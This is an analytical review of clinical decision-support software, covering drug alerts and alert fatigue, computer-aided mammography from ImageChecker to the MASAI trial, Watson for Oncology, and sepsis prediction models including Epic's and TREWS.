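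Rousseau and colleagues (2003) interviewed staff for *Practice based, longitudinal, qualitative interview study of computerised evidence based guidelines* and found that the main problems were the relevance and accuracy of the messages and their lack of flexibility. Training was limited to a one-day workshop for two people from each practice, so more of it might have increased use, but it would not have solved those problems.

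Clinicians commonly make little use of decision support, but researchers seldom measure how much they use it. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, found 443 otherwise suitable studies, but only 55 reported how often clinicians used the programs. In those 55, clinicians used them about 34% of the times they could have. When a trial finds no effect and does not report use, readers cannot tell whether clinicians rejected the advice or never looked at it.

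Use of decision support was higher when the developers had checked that the necessary patient data were available and reliable, and when they had dealt with other obstacles to the change they wanted, such as the cost of a drug. This suggests that successful decision support requires some work outside the software.

### Alert fatigue

An alert that interrupts the doctor solves the problem of the unopened guideline, but it creates the problem of alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see many unimportant warnings tend to start ignoring all of them. Roshanov and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians overrode as many as 96% of alerts, most commonly because the alerts were irrelevant, repeated or not serious.

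Developers set the threshold low to avoid missing a danger, so these alerts tend to have a low positive predictive value. Hospitals later had similar trouble with sepsis alerts. In *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good?*, Brian Strom, who studies drug safety at the University of Pennsylvania, told HCPLive that there are millions of possible drug interactions but very few have proven clinical importance.

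An override rate does not measure how often doctors make mistakes. If 40 of 1,000 alerts concern a real danger, a doctor who follows those 40 and dismisses the rest has a 96% override rate and has made no errors. Another doctor who follows only 40 of the harmless alerts has the same rate but has missed every danger. To tell them apart, someone has to review the patients' records and judge whether each override was justified.

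Some overrides are clearly justified. *Physician response to computer reminders* (McDonald, 1980) reported that doctors acted on 38.4% of events with reminders and 19.8% without, and that some wrote strong objections on the printouts. One rule called for a yearly potassium test in every patient on certain diuretics. Some doctors thought that only patients with symptoms, or those also taking the heart drug digitalis, needed the test. The study called this "a defensible position", so it would be wrong to count their refusals as errors.

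Other overrides probably do harm. A doctor who has dismissed dozens of pointless warnings may close the next one without reading it, even if it matters. The obvious remedy is to remove the pointless ones. One group cited by Roshanov and colleagues estimated that a panel could agree to eliminate up to a third of interruptive drug-interaction alerts.

Alert fatigue is a plausible reason for the small average effect, but how much it explains is unclear because the trials in the review by Kwan and colleagues hardly tested it. Only 19 of the 129 trials mentioned it in their design. Programs that took account of it did only 1.7 percentage points better than the others, with an interval from 3.5 points worse to 6.8 points better.

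Another approach is to make alerts harder to dismiss. In the analysis by Roshanov and colleagues, programs that required doctors to give a reason for overriding advice had about 11 times the odds of success, although the confidence interval was wide, from 2 to 64. Kwan and colleagues found a more modest advantage of 4.8 percentage points. Doctors may dislike the extra work, as ONCOCIN's users did when they had to justify trivial dose changes. Roshanov and colleagues warn that some doctors may accept bad advice to avoid giving a reason.

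### An alert that was hard to override

*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial, published in 2010, in which Strom's team tested a much stricter alert in two Philadelphia hospitals. The alert concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. Under the hospitals' existing practice, a pharmacist telephoned the doctor when someone ordered both.

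The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, almost all of them residents, to the new alert or the existing practice. The alert blocked the order. To go ahead, the clinician had to call the pharmacy or state on the screen that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

The alert changed prescribing far more than most decision support does. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of 148 events in the comparison group, where the computer showed no alert but recorded events that would have triggered one. This gap may exaggerate the alert's advantage over pharmacists, who might not always have called within ten minutes. The alert's effect weakened after the first three months, although a difference remained at the end.

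But some patients needed both warfarin and the antibiotic. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The researchers found no infection or clot caused by these delays, but they affected four of only 52 patients whose orders had triggered the alert, about one in 13.

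The university's ethics board stopped the trial early. It had originally questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the comparison group, because its members were so sure the alert would work. Strom and Schinnar could not say whether the alert had done more good than harm, since nobody had reviewed how many patients bled after receiving both drugs. For the same reason, the trial cannot show how many of the comparison group's repeat orders were mistakes.

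The case against blocking orders is strongest for drug combinations like this one, which are dangerous for most patients but necessary for a few. Strom told HCPLive that hospitals should use alerts that block orders "extremely judiciously". He considered them suitable, for example, when a doctor prescribes isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

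## Software that reads mammograms, 1998 to 2026

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots on mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. Unlike MYCIN or the Leeds program, it was widely adopted. Radiologists in the United States came to use it for most screening mammograms, although the largest studies of everyday practice found no benefit.

### How the first software worked

In June 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved ImageChecker, made by R2 Technology of California. A laser scanner converted the X-ray film into a digital image. Software searched the image for masses and microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can indicate cancer, and marked any it found. The approval record, FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, specifies that the radiologist should read the film unaided before looking at the marks. The radiologist then returned to the marked areas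 on the film and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

Unlike MYCIN, ImageChecker did not need anyone to type in findings, and its advice arrived while the radiologist was making the decision. But it added a second look at every mammogram without replacing any existing work. It was also expensive, listing at $179,500 according to Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998). Edward Sickles, a leading breast radiologist, told the magazine that it was "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist".

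### What the approval tests measured

The FDA (1998) said that the manufacturer's studies had covered more than 40,000 mammograms and that the device raised the number of cancers radiologists detected from about 80 to almost 88 in every 100.

*Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000), one of the studies behind the approval, was published two years later. It examined 427 earlier mammograms of patients whose cancers were later found by screening. With hindsight, the cancer was visible on 286 of them. Panels of radiologists who did not know the outcome judged that 115 had warranted a recall, and the software correctly marked 89 of those (77%).

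The paper concluded that the software could have reduced missed cancers by 77%. That reduction would have required radiologists to act on all 89 correct marks. The paper also reported that the recall rates of 14 radiologists did not rise significantly after the software was installed, but this did not show that the radiologists had found more cancers.

The FDA's figure of almost 88 may rest on the same assumption. The agency estimated that screening missed 20 cancers for every 80 it found, and that radiologists had overlooked about half of the 20. If the software marked 77% of those 10 and radiologists acted on every mark, they would find 7.7 more cancers, for a total of 87.7.

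### Payment and adoption

Few radiologists used the software at first. In December 2000 Congress had Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, pay $15 more for a mammogram if a computer analysed it. According to AuntMinnie's *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*, the American College of Radiology had objected that the bill would let "corporate interests, rather than scientific study" determine what was medically appropriate.

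Health Imaging's *AIM* reports that among Medicare patients aged 68 to 89, use of the software rose from 4.8% of screening mammograms in 2001 to 26.9% in 2003. By 2008 it had reached 74% in the Medicare population. At Medicare's 2003 payment of $19.13 per mammogram, a practice could recover ImageChecker's original list price after about 9,400 Medicare mammograms.

The timing strongly suggests that payment drove adoption, and manufacturers evidently expected it to, since they had lobbied Congress for coverage. Digital mammography also helped, because clinics that switched from film no longer had to scan the images. Most American practices could not afford to have two radiologists read each mammogram, so a cheaper second check was attractive. Because the payment began nationwide at the same time, it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

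### What happened in everyday practice

In 2007 Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues published a study of 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities began using ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002, so the researchers could compare those facilities' results before and after. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) later covered 323,973 women who had digital mammograms between 2003 and 2009.

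| | Fenton, before software | Fenton, after | Lehman, without software | Lehman, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Mammograms leading to recall | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | not measured | not measured |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |

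In Fenton's study, for every 1,000 mammograms, radiologists recalled about 31 more women after the software arrived, and doctors performed about three more biopsies. The number of cancers found hardly changed. A larger share of the cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which often grow slowly and may never become dangerous. The software was particularly likely to mark calcifications, a common sign of this condition.

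Only 156 of the women screened with the software in Fenton's study had cancer, too few to rule out a useful gain in sensitivity. The radiologists were also new to the software. Lehman and colleagues found no improvement in a much larger sample, even when they repeated their analysis without each radiologist's first year of use.

Lehman and colleagues did not find the rise in recalls that Fenton had found. Radiologists may have learned to dismiss more of the software's marks, or digital images may have made the marks easier to judge. Neither study randomly assigned mammograms to be read with or without the software, and Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists may have used it more often for difficult images.

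Some studies were more favourable. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes one by Gromet in which the software helped single readers find more cancers with only a small increase in recalls. Health Imaging reported an estimate that Karla Kerlikowske, a physician and epidemiologist and one of Lehman's co-authors, made from pooled results. If 100,000 women were screened with the software, doctors would diagnose 50 more cancers, raise 1,190 more false alarms and biopsy 80 healthy women. That is about 24 false alarms for each additional cancer, so it is unclear even from this estimate whether women would be better off.

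Medicare nevertheless kept paying for the software until 2018, according to UCLA Health. Lehman and colleagues estimated that it cost American health care more than $400 million a year.

### How false marks change a reader's behaviour

The most optimistic estimate Lehman and colleagues considered was that the software would help a radiologist find one additional cancer per 1,000 women. To find it, the radiologist would have to pick out one useful mark among 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

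If radiologists investigated even a small fraction of those false marks, they would recall many healthy women, as happened in Fenton's study. After dismissing thousands of false marks, they might well dismiss the useful one too. Drug alerts create the same problem, but it is more extreme here because missed cancers are so rare. The software could therefore mark 77% of overlooked cancers in a test but help radiologists find very few of them in practice.

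The software can also mislead radiologists by leaving a cancer unmarked. Patient Care Online describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with and without the software. Some of the mammograms showed a visible mass that proved to be cancer within a year. Radiologists identified the masses that the software marked about 83% of the time, with or without its help. They identified the masses it left unmarked 37.4% of the time without the software and only 30.1% with it. Some apparently took the absence of a mark as reassurance, a form of automation bias.

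This could explain a worrying result in Lehman's study. The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software had a sensitivity of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this was a subgroup analysis, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.29 to 0.97, ended just below 1, the value for no difference.

### The MASAI trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, tested whether newer software could make some of the second readings unnecessary.

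The software, Transpara, learned to recognise cancer from example images. It gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues had earlier tested this score in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (2021), using the previous mammograms of 429 women whose cancers appeared between screenings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that in MASAI, one radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

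Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives later results for detection and workload. The final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), adds the cancers that appeared after screening.

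| | With software | Two readers, no software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also did 44% less reading in the software group.

An interval cancer is a cancer that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Some were visible on the mammogram, and others grew afterwards. Interval cancers were the trial's primary outcome because a new reading method that missed dangerous cancers would lead to more of them.

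MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new arrangement did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20% relative to the usual rate, a margin the researchers set in advance. The ratio of the software group's rate to the usual one was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was below 1.20, so the software met the criterion. But the confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that the software reduced interval cancers. The software group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89) or larger than two centimetres (38 compared with 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as descriptions.

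### Whether the extra cancers mattered

The main objection to screening that finds more cancers is overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient. Treating these cancers can harm patients but cannot benefit them.

Based on the rates in MASAI, radiologists found about 75 more cancers at screening in the software group, which also had about 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by much closer to 75. Most of the other extra cancers would presumably have been caught at the next screening, taken longer to appear, or never caused trouble. Chance may also explain some of the difference.

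The higher sensitivity does not settle the question. Researchers calculate it from the cancers found at screening and the interval cancers:

Sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

For the software group this gives 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. A harmless cancer found at screening raises this figure as much as a dangerous one does.

The expert panel's position paper argues that the extra cancers were a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is reasonable, since the older software's extra findings were mainly ductal carcinoma in situ, whereas in MASAI sensitivity improved for invasive cancer and not for in-situ cancer. But some small invasive cancers grow too slowly to harm an older woman. If the software mostly found cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer in the software group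 at the next round of screening. It would take much longer, and probably a larger trial, to learn whether fewer women die.

### Why the newer software did better

Better software is probably a large part of the explanation. Radiologists in MASAI found more cancers with fewer readings, and removing a second reader could not have produced that result by itself. ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective study, supports this view. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result, and any examination the software scored high enough went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than the usual two readers, so the software must have picked out cancers that both radiologists had missed.

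The changed division of work explains most of the time saved. ImageChecker gave radiologists more to look at on every film, while the MASAI arrangement removed the second reading from most examinations. The arrangement may also have improved detection, since both radiologists knew from a high score that the images deserved particular care. No group in MASAI used the new software only to mark images, or the old software to decide how many radiologists should read them, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the newer software from that of the new division of work.

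The screening programme made the software much easier to test convincingly, though it did not make it more accurate. Sweden already invited women for screening at regular intervals, which for most were 18 months to two years (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*), and public and charitable bodies paid for the trial. Britain had also used its routine screening to test the older technology. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a trial with 31,057 women that compared one reader using software with two readers. The United States could have required a similar trial before Medicare began to pay, but Congress made payment depend only on whether a computer had analysed the image.

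MASAI's results may not apply to American practices where one radiologist reads each mammogram, because those practices have no second reading to remove. American radiologists also recall far more women. In the American studies, they recalled 9% or 10% of women before the software was introduced or when working without it, compared with about 2% in MASAI's interim results from Sweden.

### Adoption of the newer software

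Early in 2026, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* described MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results. The AI-supported group had slightly fewer interval cancers, contrary to the headline. Gommers and colleagues conclude that screening programmes may consider adopting AI-supported screening.

Some clinics did not wait for the final results of MASAI, the Swedish trial. Transpara already had approval in the United States and Europe, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the use of AI in Germany's national programme. Two radiologists must still read each mammogram there, so German clinics cannot save work as the Swedish trial did unless that rule changes. The position paper cites non-randomised studies in which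 detection rose by 17% or 18% with newer software, a smaller gain than the 29% in MASAI.

The incentive to adopt this software has also changed. Many screening programmes have too few radiologists and expect more work as guidelines extend screening to younger and older women. Software that safely reduces the number of readings radiologists must do would be useful to them even without a special payment.

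## Watson for Oncology and sepsis prediction, 2011 to 2026

A program that recommends cancer treatment or predicts sepsis has to work from a patient's whole record. Mammograms look much the same at any clinic, but the contents of a record depend on local habits, such as which tests doctors order and when. The American companies IBM and Epic Systems sold programs of this kind to hundreds of hospitals before independent researchers had tested them thoroughly.

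### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson, a computer system that answers questions in ordinary language, beat two champions of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then applied the Watson name and technology to medicine. Its best-known medical product, Watson for Oncology, recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. According to The Hospitalist, doctors at Manipal Hospitals in India pressed an "Ask Watson" button in the electronic record. The program analysed more than 100 facts about the patient and labelled possible treatments green (recommended), amber (for consideration) or red (not recommended). The doctor could follow, change or reject the advice.

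Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained Watson for Oncology. In 2018 the medical news site STAT described internal IBM documents that criticised this training. According to *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, the documents said the trainers had used a few hypothetical cases instead of real patients' data, and a few specialists' opinions instead of guidelines.

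If Watson for Oncology was trained to reproduce the treatment preferences of some experts, it had more in common with MYCIN than with software that learns from patients' results. Its training could not show whether patients who received the preferred treatments lived longer. Doctors elsewhere might also have different drugs available, or patients who could not afford the recommended ones.

### Agreement with a tumour board

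Manipal's oncologists tested Watson on 638 patients with breast cancer. The hospital's tumour board, a group of 12 to 15 specialists who meet weekly to agree on treatments, had already recommended a treatment for each patient. Healio (2016) reports that oncologists who did not know the board's decisions entered the cases into Watson.

The first results, presented in 2016, look inconsistent. Healthcare IT News' *IBM Watson accurately matches oncologists' advice, study finds* reports 90% agreement between the board and Watson's green or amber options, but only 73% in a separate retrospective analysis. HMP Global Learning Network reports the 90% alongside 80% agreement for cancer that had not spread and 45% for cancer that had. The 80% and 45% must belong to the 73% result, because every patient is in one of the two groups and no mix of 80% and 45% can average 90%.

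The version of the study published in 2018 reported 93% agreement between Watson and the board. Coiera (2018) discusses this figure in *Journal Review*. By then the board had reviewed the cases of disagreement again, without seeing Watson's advice, to allow for treatments that had become available since its first decision. This probably explains much of the rise in agreement. At least one author worked for IBM.

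A 93% agreement rate would not show that Watson helped anyone. Where its recommendation matched the board's, it would have changed nothing at Manipal. The recommendations differed in about 45 of the 638 cases, and the study could not show which was better because it did not compare patients' outcomes on the two treatments. Counting amber options also made agreement easier to reach, but a doctor using the program would still have had to choose among them.

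The best argument for such a study is that a hospital with no tumour board might benefit from advice resembling a good board's. That is reasonable, but it needs to be tested in a hospital without a board, to find out whether doctors change their treatment and whether patients do better.

### The MD Anderson audit and the internal documents

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston worked with IBM on the Oncology Expert Advisor, a program separate from Watson for Oncology. ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017) explains that it was meant to analyse the records of patients with leukaemia or lung cancer, so that clinicians could offer advice and match patients with trials. An audit found that the center had spent $62.1 million on the project and skirted the University of Texas System's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62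 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). These findings are good evidence that the project was expensive and badly managed, but not that it gave bad medical advice.

STAT obtained slides that the deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health had presented in the summer of 2017 (KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*). They described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example, a patient was already bleeding severely, and Watson recommended a drug that can cause fatal bleeding (Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018)). The patient was hypothetical, so the example is evidence of a dangerous fault but not of an injury.

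IBM replied that the program was a success and had helped in the care of more than 84,000 patients. It also said that 230 hospitals used its technology and that the recommendations were based on data from real patients, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018). The claim about real patient data conflicts with the internal documents. The patient and hospital counts measure how widely hospitals used the program, not whether it helped.

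In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of its health business, the data and analytics assets of its Watson Health division, to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Nobody had shown that Watson for Oncology's advice was better than the treatment patients would otherwise have received, so it is a poor example of an accurate program that doctors ignored.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment can save lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so a reliable early warning would be valuable.

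In 2018 Epic, which makes electronic health records, released a program to predict sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a logistic regression model, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a score, here from 0 to 100. Its inputs, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medications, were already in the record. The program calculated a new score every 20 minutes. Each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert, and Epic suggested one between 5 and 8.

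Unlike MYCIN, the program therefore ran automatically, without anyone typing in data. But some of its inputs depended on what doctors already believed. A doctor who suspects sepsis typically orders a blood culture, a test for lactate (a substance that builds up when organs lack oxygen) and antibiotics. In old records, patients with these orders often turn out to have sepsis, so a model trained on the records will give the orders weight. Its score then rises after the doctor has acted. A retrospective study may count that as a successful prediction, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this problem label leakage.

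Epic's definition of sepsis made leakage more likely. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and set their onset at the time a clinician intervened.

Kamran and colleagues measured the effect of timing in 77,582 hospital stays at the university's medical center, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They scored the same model three times, each time leaving out more of the late predictions.

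| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the criteria and before any order suggesting sepsis treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In about 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had placed such an order before the patient met the criteria. The model's scores from before those orders predicted sepsis no better than chance.

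Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, overstates the case in concluding that Epic's model had learned doctors' suspicion and not physiology. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs and patients' histories but no orders, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third tests. Leakage cannot explain that drop of 0.09, but early prediction is also harder, partly because the record contains less data. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so on this comparison its reliance on orders accounts for only part of the decline.

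### The Michigan test and Epic's reply

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan had already published what they described as the first independent test of Epic's sepsis model, in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. It covered about 38,500 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% at the hospital's cutoff score of 6.

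On those figures, the model flagged about 840 of the patients with sepsis and missed about 1,700. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, so staff would have to assess eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert for each. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used different definitions of sepsis and its onset. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and left out scores that came too late.

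Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low cutoff, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. It said a higher cutoff would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. This is true, but the model already missed two thirds of patients with sepsis, and a higher cutoff would make it miss more. The cutoff of 6 was within Epic's own suggested range, and changing it could not improve the AUC, which does not depend on a cutoff.

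Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The Michigan team had said that the model caught only 7% of patients with sepsis whom clinicians had missed. The two figures appear to describe the same people, since 183 is 7% of 2,552, so the disagreement is about whether finding them was worth the effort. The model raised alerts in roughly 6,900 stays, which means staff would have assessed about 38 flagged patients for each of the 183. That might be worthwhile if each check took a minute and early treatment often saved a life, but the study measured neither.

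### Accuracy at other hospitals

Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for Epic's first model. Part of that range comes from differences in method, because Kamran and colleagues obtained the lowest figure after excluding all scores that followed treatment orders.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, made a fairer comparison by using the same method in four American health systems, and the first model's AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found a sensitivity of only 14.7% for sepsis within six hours at two county emergency departments in Houston. The median warning time was zero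 minutes, so at least half of the alerts came no earlier than the sepsis.

The Leeds program lost accuracy at new hospitals because the patients differed and doctors used words differently. Sepsis models have similar problems. Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues (2022) tried to use TREWScore, an American score for predicting septic shock, in intensive care in Utrecht, the Netherlands. In *Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock*, they describe having difficulty with the setting, the measurements the score required and the definition of the outcome.

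Epic released a revised model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, higher than the first model's at all four sites. It was still fairly accurate, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors appeared to recognise sepsis, so the leakage problem had become much smaller.

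False alarms remained common. At cutoffs that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. To catch one case that would begin within 12 hours, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts, which can cause alert fatigue. The cutoff needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's cutoff could therefore miss many more patients than it expected, or raise many more alarms.

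Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers also excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the revised model at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, without showing its scores to clinicians, so alerts could not change which patients were tested and therefore counted as having sepsis. Depending on which of three standard definitions the researchers used, the 198,494 visits included between 2,366 and 5,832 sepsis cases, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. With the definition used in training, the AUC was 0.89, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. The model may therefore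 still depend partly on doctors' actions.

Neither study measured whether patients benefited. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested better outcomes with Epic's model. In that study, Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts. But they identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis will record more mild cases, which can lower the death rate among recorded cases even if no lives are saved.

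By August 2025, organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

Johns Hopkins University and the company Bayesian Health developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) covers its use at five hospitals from April 2018 to March 2020. The research team included doctors and nurses from the hospitals, and one of its leaders, Suchi Saria, also held a position at Bayesian Health.

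A clinician could open a TREWS alert within the patient's record, see the findings behind it and enter whether the patient had sepsis. At one hospital, TREWS replaced a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met a few fixed criteria, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study of 20 clinicians.

Clinicians responded to 89% of TREWS alerts, and to 73% within three hours. Henry and colleagues cite response rates of 6% to 45% for earlier systems. The low number of alerts probably helped. TREWS flagged 6.7% of 469,419 patient visits, while Epic's first model flagged 18% of stays at Michigan. About a quarter of the patients TREWS flagged had sepsis by the researchers' definition, twice the share at Michigan, even though sepsis was less common among the patients TREWS screened.

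TREWS flagged 82% of sepsis patients, but this figure is not directly comparable with the 33% at Michigan. Of the 8,033 sepsis patients it flagged, only 3,775 had no antibiotic order before the alert and then received antibiotics within 24 hours. Doctors may already have been treating many of the others.

Familiarity also seems to have mattered. Emergency department staff, and clinicians who had recently responded to an alert, were each 22% more likely than others to respond within three hours. Clinicians were less likely to respond promptly after a day with many alerts.

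Clinicians sometimes responded to a warning by dismissing it. Henry and colleagues looked at 2,463 promptly evaluated alerts for patients who had sepsis and went on to need a substantial course of antibiotics. Clinicians dismissed 712 of these alerts (29%), more often when the patient lacked typical symptoms. Yet a warning could be especially useful for patients without typical symptoms, because a doctor is less likely to recognise their sepsis unaided.

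### Whether TREWS saved lives

When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, patients with sepsis received their first antibiotic order about 1.85 hours sooner than when clinicians dismissed the alert or did not evaluate it in time. Roy Adams, Henry and colleagues examined deaths among 6,877 patients with sepsis in a 2022 *Nature Medicine* study. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences between patients.

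If TREWS caused that difference, it saved about one life for every 30 promptly confirmed alerts in patients with sepsis. But the study did not randomize prompt confirmation. Clinicians chose which alerts to confirm, and Henry and colleagues found that they were more likely to dismiss alerts for patients with severe, complicated illness, who are more likely to die whatever the clinician does with the alert. A less busy or more attentive team might also confirm alerts sooner and give better care in other ways. The researchers could adjust for recorded differences, but not for everything a doctor notices at the bedside.

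The comparison also does not show what would have happened without TREWS, which a hospital would want to know before buying it. All the patients were in hospitals that used the program, so the result concerns how clinicians responded to it. Mirugwe calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality and thinks clinicians' involvement in the design was a major reason TREWS performed better. Their involvement may well have made the program easier to use, but the study was observational and did not test Mirugwe's explanation.

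### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

In one of a few randomized trials of sepsis alerts, MetroHealth in Ohio used an early version of Epic's model in the emergency department and sent the alerts to pharmacists as well as doctors. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) reported in *Improving timeliness of antibiotic administration* that patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The alert group also spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The trial had only about 600 patients, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that even a mediocre model can help when someone is responsible for acting on its alerts.

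A cluster-randomised trial at a hospital in Thailand also found faster treatment. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of patients with sepsis in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% of the others. Time to antibiotics is a process outcome, but it is plausibly linked to survival.

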